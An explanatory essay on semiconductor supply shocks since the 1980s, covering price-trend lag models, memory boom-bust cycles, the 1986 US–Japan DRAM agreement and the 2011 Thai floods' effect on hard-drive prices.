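# Semiconductor supply shocks since the 1980s and whether they halted computing trends

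## How to tell whether a shortage delays a price trend or ends it

Computing has become cheaper for as long as companies have sold computers, but supply shocks have repeatedly left buyers short of chips or drives since the 1980s. A supply shock, in the broad sense used here, is an event that suddenly leaves less of a product available than buyers want at the old price, whether because supply fell or because demand jumped. (Economists use the term more narrowly, for a sudden change in supply, and call a jump in demand a demand shock.) These shocks include the US–Japan memory-chip agreement of 1986, the Thai floods of 2011, the pandemic that contributed to the chip shortage of 2020–2023, export bans, and the recent demand for artificial intelligence (AI), which has caused shortages of AI processors and memory. Prices rose or stopped falling in each case. It is less clear whether they later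 resumed falling at the old rate, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures that rate.

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon discs called wafers, in factories called fabs, and measure a fab's capacity in wafers per month. DRAM is the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now dominate its production. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI accelerator (a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU) to feed it data quickly. An AI server needs roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one, according to Fortune (2026). Large regular buyers of memory negotiate a contract price, usually for a month or a quarter, while the spot price is the open-market price for immediate purchase.

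### Three outcomes and a measure of delay

A price-performance trend is the rate at which a dollar buys more computing, memory or storage each year. Seen from the other side, it is the rate at which a fixed amount of any of these gets cheaper, and over long periods the fall has been roughly exponential:

P(t) = P0·e^(−rt)

Here P0 is the starting price, t the number of years since, and r the rate of decline. On a logarithmic scale, the price falls in a straight line. AI Impacts calculated in *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* that the price fell by an average of about 36 percent a year between 1957 and 2018, so r is about 0.45 and the price halved about every year and a half.

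Suppose a shock lifts the price to k times its trend value. Buyers then pay what the trend line gave at some earlier date, and the distance back to that date is the lag. Setting k·e^(−rt) equal to e^(−r(t − lag)) and solving gives

lag = ln(k)/r years.

Where prices halve every two years, r is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35, and a doubling of the price costs exactly two years. (In general a doubling costs one halving time, whatever that is.)

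The possible outcomes differ in how the lag changes after the shock. If the price falls faster than usual until it rejoins the old line, the lag shrinks to zero. If the price resumes its old rate of decline from a higher level, the lag stays constant, which is a delay. If the price declines more slowly from then on, the lag keeps growing, which is a slowdown. A stall is a slowdown in which the price almost stops falling, so the lag grows by about a year every year. In the table below, a product costs 100 in year 0 and its price halves every two years until a shock in year 2 doubles it. In the slowdown row, the price then halves only every four years.

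| | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Lag in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 50 | 12.5 | 3.1 | none |
| Return to the old line | 100 | 12.5 | 3.1 | none |
| Delay | 100 | 25 | 6.3 | 2 years |
| Slowdown | 100 | 50 | 25 | 6 years |

When the price returns to its pre-shock level, it is still above the trend, which has kept falling in the meantime. In the delay row, the price is back at 50 by year 4, but without the shock it would have been 25. If the price takes T years after the shock to return to its pre-shock level, it is exactly T years behind the trend at that moment.

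The lag also depends heavily on the assumed trend. AI Impacts found that since 2010 the same DRAM series had fallen by only about 15 percent a year. On that slower trend, a doubling of price is a setback of 4.3 years rather than 1.5. For GPUs, the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 to 3 years, depending on the sample, so a doubling of GPU prices would be a setback of about the same length. A claim that a shortage caused a four-year delay therefore means little unless the reader knows which r it uses and which years that r covers.

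### Do shocks fade or stay?

Before looking at any particular shortage, it helps to know which outcome is normal. Two simple models give different answers. Write y for the logarithm of the price and μ for its average yearly change (so μ is −r). In the first model the price scatters around a fixed line:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

The disturbance e_t belongs to year t alone, and next year's price owes nothing to it. The second model is a random walk with drift:

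y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year now starts from the previous year's level, so a shock n_t shifts the level permanently but does not change μ. Just after its shock, the product in the table is at 100, while the line is at 50. A forecaster who assumes the fixed line expects a return to it and predicts 25 two years later, a fall of three quarters. One who assumes the random walk expects the delay to be permanent and predicts 50. Neither expects a slowdown, which would require μ to change.

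Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on price and cost records for 53 technologies. At each past date, they estimated the drift from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The random walk beat the fixed line on average, most clearly at short horizons. Its errors grew with the horizon roughly as the theory predicts, in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used in the estimate. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. Lasting changes of trend did occur, but they were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Beyond 11 years, where the data are sparse, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted.

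Their estimates put the average yearly change in the log price of DRAM at −0.45 over 37 years, with a standard deviation of 0.38. (The average was −0.50 for transistors and −0.58 for hard drives.) Changes within one standard deviation of the average therefore range from a 7 percent fall to a 56 percent fall. If the noise is normally distributed, prices should fail to fall in roughly one year out of eight even without an unusual event. A doubling of the price in one year is much less likely, since it lies three standard deviations above the average.

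By the same arithmetic, a delay can easily look like a slowdown. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last prices in the window. If DRAM prices double relative to trend in the final year of a five-year window, the estimated drift moves from −0.45 to −0.31. The estimated price decline then shrinks from 36 to 27 percent a year, even though the underlying rate has not changed.

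There are reasons to doubt that the random walk fits memory prices in particular. Most of the 53 series are short, many come from the chemical industry, and Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, also showed that a series that stays close to a trend line can look like a random walk in standard tests if the line breaks once. Perron treated the crash of 1929 as a one-time change in level and the oil shock of 1973 as a change in slope, which correspond to a delay and a slowdown. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to taking those dates as given. The same objection applies to chips, because anyone who picks a break date after looking at the price chart will find breaks easily.

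Another approach predicts cost from experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested a version of it on 51 products and technologies, again letting shocks accumulate. The two approaches give the same forecast when cumulative production grows at a steady rate, as it does fairly steadily for most products. The forecasts differ when a shock changes how much factories make. A flood that stops production also stops the learning, which would delay later cost reductions. A surge in demand that keeps every fab running at full capacity would not delay them, and might even bring them forward. This assumes that experience causes the lower costs, which Lafond and colleagues leave open because falling prices also raise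 production.

### Why memory shortages tend to end in gluts

The random walk doesn't explain why prices move, but the memory industry has a well-known mechanism that pushes them back down. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) traces it to the fact that demand can change in weeks, while large additions to supply take years. When a new kind of computer needs more memory than anyone planned for, existing fabs soon fill up and the price rises. High margins then pay for new capacity, which several makers order at about the same time.

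A new fab usually takes two to four years, including permits and planning, according to VerWey (2021). *No Permits, No Fabs* examined 635 fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 and found an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Build times vary widely by location. Semiconductor Digest cites an estimate from an executive at the fab builder Exyte that one very large fab took about 20 months in Taiwan, compared with 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. Chipmakers can increase output faster by moving existing lines to a denser manufacturing process. Samsung's 1c process yields about 70 percent more bits per wafer than its 1a process when both produce the same share of working chips, but a new process produces many defective chips at first, so the full gain takes time.

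By the time new supply arrives, the maker has already spent the money to build the fab. It is better off running the fab as long as each bit sells for more than the cash cost of producing it, so output stays high while prices fall. Lee (2015), in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*, adds a reason why firms overbuild even when they expect a glut. DRAM makers compete almost entirely on cost per bit, which larger scale and newer processes both lower, so a firm that holds back may not survive until the next boom. After the shortage of 2006, DRAM makers kept expanding through 2007 despite mounting losses. In 2008 the price fell below the cost of materials, and two large makers, Qimonda and Elpida, eventually left the industry.

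Memory shortages have repeatedly been followed by steep price falls. Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8 and caused a shortage in 1993–1994; companies announced about 50 new fabs in 1995–1996, and prices fell by more than 60 percent. The boom of 2017–2018 ended with contract prices for PC memory dropping nearly 30 percent in a single quarter (TrendForce, *Q1 DRAM Contract Prices Witness Sharpest Decline Since 2011*, 2019). After the pandemic shortage, DRAM prices fell 31.4 percent in one quarter and 34.4 percent in the next, a combined drop of 55 percent (Kim, *World sees historic collapse in memory chip prices*, 2023). Lee had expected the cycle to fade once only three large makers were left and could limit their own expansion. The two later busts count against that, though Patel and colleagues think the remaining makers have become more careful with investment,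 which would make a glut less severe.

So there is some reason to hope that memory prices will return to their old trend, or at least part of the way. The statistics do not rule this out, because Farmer and Lafond's extended model links each year's shock only to the year after it and would mostly miss a glut that arrives two or three years after a shortage. Almost any trend seems to have ended if it is measured at the top of a boom, and a shortage seems to have done no harm if the measurement is taken at the bottom of a glut. It is therefore better to compare one peak with another, or the average of one whole cycle with the average of the next.

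### Misleading prices and mistaken causes

List prices can hide a shortage completely. Nvidia launched its RTX 3080 graphics card at $700, but the average eBay price passed $2,000 in late February 2021, as Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) shows. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.3 years, paying three times the list price put anyone who had to buy that week about 3.6 years behind the trend. Epoch AI's series on the performance per dollar of AI accelerators uses release prices, so it does not capture markups like this. The series is still good evidence of what each new generation offers, but it is a poor guide to what a buyer without a supply contract paid.

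Memory prices also need careful comparison, because sources measure them differently. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, from November 2025, reports that growth in the average selling price of DRAM, including HBM, had been slowing since a peak in 2024, even as the spot price per bit soared. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a public dataset, takes part of its series from the cheapest retail listing each month and doesn't adjust for inflation, whereas AI Impacts does. Joining two such series at the time of a shock could create a false break in the trend or hide a real one.

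It is harder to establish whether the shortage itself caused a lasting change in the trend. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015) faced the same problem with recessions in *Inflation and Activity*, which examines 122 recessions in 23 countries. Output stayed below its earlier trend after about two-thirds of them, and in about half of those cases the gap kept widening. They were reluctant to attribute all of this to the recessions, because a third factor, such as a financial crisis, might have caused both the recession and the weak growth, or people might have cut their spending because they already expected weaker growth. Their method is also useful for studying shortages. They excluded the two years before each recession from the trend to avoid starting from a boom, allowed for growth that was already slowing, and measured the gap three to seven years after the recession ended. By that standard,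 it is too early to classify a memory shortage that is still under way in late 2026.

DRAM prices show how a supply shock could be wrongly blamed for slowing a trend. Evertiq's *Are major DRAM suppliers stunting DRAM demand?* reports figures from the market researcher IC Insights showing that the price per bit fell by 33 percent a year from 1978 to 2012 but by only 3 percent a year from 2012 to 2017. Part of the difference arises because the second period ends in a boom year, 2017, when the price jumped 47 percent. If the 3 percent is a compound rate over five yearly changes, the price fell by an average of about 13 percent a year in the four years before that jump, close to what AI Impacts found for the period since 2010. That is still a large slowdown, and it began within a few years of the 2008 glut, the departure of weaker makers and the 2010 boom, so timing alone could suggest that any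 of them caused it. But Patel and colleagues point to a physical limit. A DRAM cell stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors have become so narrow, and hold so few electrons, that shrinking them further makes the signal hard to read. Density rose about a hundredfold per decade in the industry's best years but only about twofold in the last decade. A limit of that kind would have slowed the trend even without a shortage.

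## The US–Japan memory-chip agreement and the shortage of 1987–1989

Memory prices rose in 1987 after falling for about twenty years. *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm, 1993) describes the increases of 1987 and 1988 as the first substantial and sustained ones in the chip industry's recorded history. According to Ernie (2016), the Chicago Tribune compared the shortage of 1988 to the oil shortages of the 1970s. Ernie mainly blames chipmakers for underestimating demand, but computer makers and some economists blamed a 1986 agreement between the US and Japanese governments, which was meant to stop Japanese firms from selling chips too cheaply.

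### The slump of 1985 and the dumping cases

Shipments of small computers in the United States grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8 percent in 1985. A Texas Instruments spokesman quoted in Peddie's *Remember the memory crunch of 1988?* recalled a "tremendously overextended" market in which many PC makers fought over the same small share. Chip prices collapsed, and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 percent, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996). Of the US companies that sold DRAM on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business.

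Japanese firms' share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30 percent in 1978 to about 75 percent in 1986, while the US share fell from 70 to 20 percent. US chipmakers accused the Japanese firms of dumping, which in trade law means exporting at less than the home price or less than an official estimate of cost plus profit. Irwin thinks the slump in demand did more damage than the imports. Weaker demand accounted for three-quarters of the fall in US chip companies' revenue in 1985, and lost market share accounted for the rest. Japanese firms also lost money and laid off workers that year.

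The dumping cases went ahead anyway. In June 1985 Micron filed a complaint against four Japanese makers of 64K DRAM chips (K stands for 1,024 bits). Each generation of DRAM stored four times as many bits per chip as the one before. In December the US Commerce Department opened a case on 256K and larger chips without waiting for a company to complain. In March 1986 it announced preliminary dumping margins for these chips that averaged about 40 percent and exceeded 100 percent for one firm.

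A dumping margin is the gap between the US price and the official "fair" price, so a large margin did not prove that a firm was selling at a loss. Irwin's longer study, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), points out that the law required adding a profit of at least 8 percent to the cost estimate. In the 64K case, only one Japanese firm supplied profit data that the Commerce Department could verify. That firm had earned more than 8 percent, and the department assumed the same profit rate for the others.

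Japan now faced automatic duties on its largest chip export to the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chipmakers, had also filed a petition about barriers to foreign chips in Japan, which could lead to further sanctions. The two governments reached a settlement on July 30, 1986, and signed it on September 2.

### How the agreement raised prices

Under the settlement, the Commerce Department suspended its case on 256K and larger DRAM. In return, each Japanese exporter reported its US sales and its actual and expected production costs. Each quarter, the department used these data to calculate a fair market value for each company, which was the minimum price it could charge in the United States. The values differed between companies so that a low-cost producer could still undercut its rivals.

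A price floor in the United States alone would have left US chipmakers exposed to cheap Japanese chips everywhere else and made the country an expensive place to build computers. The SIA therefore insisted on a rule for third countries, but the wording was vague. In the agreement, which GATT circulated as *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States of America* (1986), Japan promises only to monitor costs and export prices "as appropriate". Both governments also say they intend to avoid policies that encourage "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity". A separate secret letter recorded the US industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years.

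Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) enforced the agreement. According to Flamm, exporters needed a license, which in practice MITI granted only if the price was above its minimum. Foreign buyers had to register with MITI, and each shipment needed a certificate from the original manufacturer, which made it harder to buy chips cheaply from Japanese wholesalers and take them abroad. MITI also gave informal guidance on how much each region should receive. Since Japanese firms made 80 to 90 percent of the world's DRAM by then, these controls in effect set a minimum world price outside Japan.

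MITI also tried to limit output. It published supply and demand forecasts that served as production targets, and in February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent production cut. It had no legal power to order one, but it could delay export licenses for firms that ignored the guidance.

In August 1986, the Commerce Department based its first fair market values on old production data, even though costs were falling quickly. By late September, the US price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. The department lowered the values the next quarter, but chips remained much cheaper in Asia. Irwin repeats stories of traders who flew chips to Canada or Mexico and drove them into the United States. A car trunk holds about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 made a single trip worth more than $40,000.

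The US government concluded that Japan was not honoring the agreement, and on April 17, 1987, President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on $135 million of these goods were a response to dumping in third countries, and the rest were a response to the lack of progress in opening the Japanese market. Because of the tariffs, Japanese firms followed MITI's guidance more closely, and by November the US government was satisfied on third-country dumping and had lifted the tariffs imposed for it. The European Community had objected to the higher prices its chip buyers paid, and in 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of prices in third countries broke trade rules. Japan announced that it would stop the monitoring, but in 1989 it agreed on minimum export prices directly with the Community.

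### Prices during the shortage

The price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin. A megabyte takes 32 of these chips, so its cost rose from about $70 to $112. Flamm measured the change more carefully, using contracts between DRAM makers and a small group of European and North American electronics companies. The table shows the change in price from the first quarter of one year to the first quarter of the next, adjusted for chip speed, packaging and order size. A given chip's price per bit changes by the same percentage as its price.

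| Chip | 1986–87 | 1987–88 | 1988–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | +46% | +18% | +62% |
| 256K | +10% | +33% | +61% |
| 1M | no data | +19% | +2% |

The increases for 256K and 1M chips in 1987–88 are probably somewhat too high, because Flamm had to estimate earlier prices for newly introduced versions. By early 1989, a 256K chip still cost about 2.4 times as much as it had three years earlier. The price of the 1M (1,024K) chip stayed flat in its early years, which was also a large departure from the usual pattern because new chips normally get cheaper very quickly.

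Estimates of the price increase vary. Between 1986 and 1988, the average annual price of a 256K chip rose by 32 percent according to the market research firm Dataquest and by 71 percent according to the consultancy Integrated Circuit Engineering. Flamm's own index for US customers rose by 56 percent. Flamm considers Dataquest's estimates less reliable after 1985 because they combined a limited survey with analysts' judgment.

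The price also depended on how a company bought its chips. Large users bought about 70 percent of all DRAM directly from producers under contract. Authorized distributors and the spot market, then called the grey market, each supplied roughly 15 percent. US contract prices for 256K chips rose by about 60 percent between early 1987 and early 1988, while retail spot prices quadrupled. Contracts were seldom legally binding, but suppliers generally treated the contract price as a ceiling. Some, however, canceled orders or delivered less than promised. Purchasing managers told Flamm that in a severe shortage the main problem was often getting enough chips.

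None of these figures includes the savings from moving to a newer generation of chips. An index by Ellen Dulberger, which Jack Triplett reproduces in a comment on Flamm's paper, does include them. With the 1982 price of memory set at 100, the index was 14 in 1986, 12 in 1987 and 13 in 1988. Memory as a whole therefore became only slightly more expensive in 1988, but its price had fallen by about 39 percent a year between 1974 and 1984. By the definitions used here, this was a stall of about two years.

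Computers kept getting cheaper, but more slowly. A US government price index for mainframe processors fell by an average of 17 percent a year between 1982 and 1987, then by only about 5 percent in both 1988 and 1989. The shortage probably contributed, because chips had grown from 6.4 percent of the value of US computer production in 1982 to 15 percent in 1986. However, the index is erratic. It fell by 34 percent in 1985 and 8 percent in 1986, so two slow years are weak evidence on their own.

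### Did the agreement cause the shortage?

Flamm thought it reasonable to suspect that the agreement had set off the price increases, and computer makers blamed it with much less caution. The SIA had lobbied for the agreement, and a study it commissioned in 1989 emphasized recovering demand and a difficult move to the next generation of chips. Irwin attributes the price bubble mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers, but also to the output cuts that MITI had encouraged, which by then had affected investment in new capacity.

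Investment figures support the view that a shortage was likely anyway. *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (Parsons, 1999) gives yearly chip investment by Japanese firms. Four of the largest, NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu, together invested 549 billion yen in 1984, 160 billion in 1986 and 190 billion in 1987. Their investment had therefore fallen by about 70 percent before MITI recommended its output cut in February 1987, and losses in the slump are enough to explain most of that fall. A new fab takes two years or more to plan and build, so the low investment of 1985 and 1986 would have reduced supply around 1988.

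The agreement may still have slowed the recovery in investment. Flamm argued in later work that some Japanese firms held back capacity under pressure from MITI even after demand had picked up. Parsons finds mixed evidence for this. Toshiba, then the largest DRAM maker, kept its investment low relative to production in the late 1980s, which is consistent with Flamm's argument. NEC and Fujitsu, which also made a lot of memory, increased theirs considerably. These figures cover all kinds of chips, and memory was only about 30 percent of Japanese chip production, so they could hide cuts in DRAM investment. Economic theory is also inconclusive, because a guaranteed minimum price makes investment less risky and could lead firms to build more.

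Strong demand and a new chip generation are not enough to explain the price increase. In 1984 US chip shipments grew by a third in value, faster than in 1987 or 1988, but Dulberger's memory price index fell by 23 percent. New DRAM generations had arrived about every three years since the mid-1970s without causing a sustained rise in prices. The move to 1M chips may have been unusually hard, but to explain the increase it would have had to be much harder than the earlier transitions.

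The price floors are not a complete explanation either. They also applied to Japanese EPROMs, a type of chip that keeps its data when the power is off, and EPROM prices did not soar. Irwin argues that Japanese producers could not raise EPROM prices much because US firms had never left that market. US DRAM prices were also well above the estimated fair market values in 1989, when MITI was intervening less, so the floors could not have been directly holding them up. Irwin and Flamm both see signs that Japanese producers had instead learned from the export controls to restrain output together, without an explicit cartel.

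The best evidence that policy made the shortage worse is that long-term supply prices in Japan hardly changed while the US price of a 256K chip rose by about 60 percent. A worldwide surge in demand alone should have raised prices similarly for Japanese buyers. Loyalty may explain part of the gap, since Japanese suppliers tended to serve long-standing customers first when chips were scarce. Even the SIA's president complained in September 1987 that MITI was creating shortages through production controls, which is hard to reconcile with the association's later emphasis on demand.

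The price floors almost certainly caused the jump in US prices in September 1986, when demand was still weak. The larger increase of 1988 probably had several causes. Demand recovered after two years of very low investment, and Japanese controls on exports and output made chips scarcer outside Japan. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because they affected the same few producers at the same time.

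### Why the floors rewarded Japanese chipmakers

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the price floor hurt US industry more than Japanese industry because it ignored the learning curve, the fall in unit cost as makers gain experience. An early sale brings in money and lowers the cost of later chips, so it can make sense for a firm to sell its first chips below cost even if it isn't trying to drive out its rivals.

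Suppose a maker's first million chips cost $5 each and its next nine million cost $1 each. The average is $1.40, so a maker that charges $1.40 from the beginning breaks even over the life of the chip, after losing $3.6 million on the first million. A regulator that looks only at current cost, and adds 8 percent for profit, will require a price of $5.40 at first. The early loss then becomes a profit of $400,000. If the later price stays at $1.40, the maker ends up $4 million ahead. (This assumes that buyers take just as many chips at the higher price, which exaggerates the gain.)

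Baldwin estimates that Japanese firms accounted for about 90 percent of memory output, so most of the extra profit went to the firms that the agreement was supposed to discipline. An import duty would have given the US Treasury at least some of that money. Market analysts put Japanese profits on 1M chips alone at $1.2 billion in 1988. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement cost US chip users $1.2 billion and gave foreign producers $835 million and US producers $260 million. Japanese computer makers also benefited, because the price floor did not apply inside Japan and they could buy memory for less than their foreign competitors.

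Baldwin's argument explains the early effect of the price floors better than it explains the profits of 1988 and 1989. Once the market price was well above the fair market values, producers gained from the scarcity regardless of how the Commerce Department calculated costs.

Some US firms also benefited. DRAM brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But the high prices did not bring back the US companies that had left the market. In June 1989 several chip and computer companies started a joint venture, U.S. Memories, to make DRAM in the United States. It collapsed in January 1990 after other large buyers, including Apple and Sun Microsystems, declined to commit to future purchases.

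### Korean entry and the end of the floors

New supply came from South Korea instead. The agreement did not cover Samsung, Goldstar or Hyundai, and according to Irwin the high world price sped up their entry into DRAM. The Korean firms also used the shortage to charge more. In Flamm's sample, Korean 1M chips cost about 11 percent more than comparable ones from Japanese suppliers, although this figure rests on only four contracts. In the summer of 1988 Samsung tried to raise its prices so far that its US distributors said they could no longer compete.

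Japanese firms also expanded again. The four companies whose investment had fallen to 160 billion yen in 1986 invested 473 billion in 1990. DRAM prices began to fall sharply in early 1990, before the agreement expired, and Samsung stopped compensating its distributors for chips that lost value in their warehouses.

IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded the Computer Systems Policy Project in early 1989 to represent computer makers, who had been poorly organized when the agreement was signed. US trade officials told the new group and the SIA to settle their differences before the talks with Japan began. In a joint proposal in October 1990, the two groups called the antidumping rules a success and recommended ending them. The governments renewed the agreement in June 1991 without fair market values for DRAM, but kept a fast procedure for new dumping complaints. They also moved the target of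 a 20 percent foreign share of Japan's chip market from the secret letter into the public text, with a deadline at the end of 1992. Foreign firms reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of that year.

Micron brought another dumping case in 1992, this time against the Korean producers. The preliminary dumping margin for Samsung was 87 percent, and South Korea offered an agreement like the one with Japan. Micron opposed the offer, and the US government did not pursue it. The Korean firms then supplied their cost data, and the final margins fell to between 0.7 and 7.2 percent, too low to affect prices much.

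### How far did memory fall behind its trend?

Estimating the lag requires a long price series. John McCallum's retail data, which Stanford uses for the years before mid-2024, may follow the spot market more than the contract prices that applied to most sales. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, instead combines average worldwide selling prices for each size of DRAM chip into one index. That index fell by 45.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1980 and by 43.5 percent a year from 1980 to 1985. At the average rate of about 45 percent a year, prices halve every 14 months.

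From early 1985 to early 1995, memory prices fell by only about 91 percent. At the earlier rate, the same fall would have taken four years, so by 1995 prices were six years behind their old trend. The next table repeats the calculation for other dates and adds a comparison with the slower long-run decline of 36 percent a year that AI Impacts found for 1957–2018. Both lags are measured from early 1985.

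| Date | Average yearly fall since the previous date | Lag behind the 1974–1985 trend | Lag behind the long-run trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | 24.7% | 2.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Early 1995 | 17.4% | 6.0 years | 4.7 years |
| Late 1999 | 46.4% | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |

Prices fell further behind the 1974–1985 trend for ten years, and then the lag stayed almost constant because prices were again falling about as fast as they had before 1985. This looks like a temporary slowdown that left a delay of nearly six years. Measured against the long-run trend instead, prices made up more than a third of the lag after 1995.

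The 1986 agreement does not explain most of this lag. More than half of it arose after 1990, and prices fell more slowly from 1990 to 1995 than from 1985 to 1990, even though the price floors ended in 1991. Flamm attributes the slow decade to a series of trade disputes involving Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese memory makers, of which the 1986 agreement was only one. The shortage that followed the spread of Windows also raised prices toward the end of the period. Dulberger's index allows a narrower estimate based on two peaks, the boom of 1984 and the shortage of 1988. Memory prices fell by about 30 percent a year between them, compared with 39 percent in the previous decade, which put prices 1.1 years behind trend in 1988. A reasonable estimate of the delay during the shortage itself is therefore one to two and a half years, only part of which was due to the agreement.

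The return to the old rate of decline after 1995 looks stronger than it was, because the period starts in a boom and includes the glut that followed. Over the whole of the 1990s, prices fell by about 33 percent a year, clearly less than before 1985 but close to the long-run average. The decline also sped up because chipmakers began introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every two years in the mid-1990s, instead of every three. Flamm calculates that this change alone would have raised the yearly fall in the cost of a transistor from about 21 percent to almost 30 percent. The faster schedule grew out of SEMATECH, a research consortium that US chipmakers had set up with government money in response to Japanese competition.

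The fast rate of price decline did not last either. Official Korean and Japanese price indexes for memory chips, which include flash memory as well as DRAM, fell 24 to 32 percent a year in the first half of the 2000s.

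## The 2011 floods in Thailand and hard-drive prices

In October 2011, floods stopped factories in Thailand that made hard drives and their parts, and the price of some drives almost tripled within a month. Hard drives store data as magnetic spots on spinning disks, and most PCs and data centers relied on them at the time. The cause of this shortage is much clearer than that of the memory shortage of the late 1980s. Manufacturers repaired most of the damage within a year, but storage costs took about two years to return to their pre-flood level and have since fallen much more slowly than they did before the floods.

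### Why one flood stopped so many factories

Thailand made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, second only to China, according to figures from the market researcher IHS iSuppli cited in *Thailand flooding could affect PC supplies, prices* (Robertson, 2011). Competition had pushed the industry into low-cost countries. In *Offshoring as Process Innovation*, Igami (2013) estimated a model of drive makers' location choices and found that as more rivals moved, the incentive to move grew and firms became increasingly likely either to follow or to leave the industry. Competition does not explain why so much production settled in the same few industrial parks. Suppliers probably gained from being close to the assembly plants, since a plant cannot finish a drive until every part has arrived.

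Two of those parts, the slider and the spindle motor, were chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers controlled them and buyers could not quickly replace them. The slider is a tiny block that carries the read-write head a few nanometers above the disk, and the spindle motor turns the disks. Nidec, a Japanese company that makes most of the world's spindle motors, had plants in the flooded area. John Monroe of the research firm Gartner estimated that the floods affected roughly half of all spindle-motor production.

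Western Digital, which sold about a third of the world's hard drives, made more than half of its own in Thailand. Its *Form 8-K* (2011), a filing with US regulators, describes how the flood reached its plants. The company halted production around October 10 and moved equipment to higher floors. Over the following weekend, water overcame the defenses of the Bang Pa-in industrial park and submerged what was left on the ground floors. The defenses of the Navanakorn park failed on October 17, and water entered the company's buildings there the next night. The flooded buildings contained assembly and test lines and most of the company's slider production.

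Water also entered a third park, Bangkadi. According to the blog post *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month* (mrb, 2011), these three parks contained all of Western Digital's and Toshiba's plants in Thailand. Seagate's factories stayed dry, but the company could not get enough components.

### Shipments and prices after the flood

The table shows quarterly shipments for the whole industry and Western Digital's average price per drive and gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs). The figures come from Western Digital's *Form 8-K* (2012) and a fact sheet, *Exhibit 99.2* (Western Digital, 2014).

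| Quarter | Industry shipments (millions) | Western Digital's average price | Its gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2011 | 176 | $46 | 20% |
| Oct–Dec 2011 | 119 | $69 | 32% |
| Jan–Mar 2012 | 146 | $68 | 32% |
| Apr–Jun 2012 | 157 | $65 | 31% |
| Jul–Sep 2012 | 139 | $62 | 30% |
| Oct–Dec 2012 | 136 | $62 | 28% |
| Apr–Jun 2013 | 133 | $60 | 28% |
| Apr–Jun 2014 | 138 | $56 | 28% |

Shipments fell by a third in one quarter, to 119 million drives. About 11 million of those came from stock that predated the flood, according to StorageReview's *Western Digital Q2 2012 28.5 Million Drives Shipped*, so output probably fell by almost 40 percent. That is more than the 25 percent of drives that IHS thought Thailand usually made. Either the shortage of parts also stopped assembly lines in other countries, or Thailand's share was larger than IHS thought. An investors' analysis on the Chinese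 business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), puts the share at 53 percent.

Western Digital sold half as many drives as in the previous quarter but earned a larger gross profit, $648 million compared with $541 million. (Flood damage and related expenses then cost it $199 million, so its net income fell.)

Retail prices rose faster than the prices manufacturers received. On the online store Newegg, mrb saw the cheapest 1-terabyte (TB) drives rise from $50 to $140 in a month. The price per terabyte rose 80 percent for 2 TB drives and 30 percent for 3 TB drives, which left the largest drives cheaper per terabyte than the smallest. One 2 TB Western Digital model rose from $70 to $245 in less than a month and had fallen to $163 by December, according to CDRinfo's *HDD Prices Remain High Despite Industry Recovery From Flood* (2012). A broader retail average, weighted by each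 drive's popularity, rose from 5.5 to 9.5 cents per gigabyte, according to Iyer's *HDDs Return to Pre-Flood Prices*.

### What IHS forecast and what happened

The factories recovered fairly quickly. Western Digital restarted slider production on January 22, 2012, and expected to regain full capacity in the quarter ending that September. By late May, the industry's capacity was at or near its pre-flood level, according to CDRinfo.

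In June 2012 IHS iSuppli forecast that shipments would reach 176 million drives in the third quarter, slightly more than a year earlier. But it expected prices to stay above their pre-flood level until 2014, as Supply Chain HQ reported in *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012). By its count, the average price per drive had risen from $51 to $66. IHS calculated that returning to the old level would take about four consecutive quarterly declines of 6 percent. No such run had occurred in the previous three years, according to the IHS report that Eddy (2012) quotes in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*.

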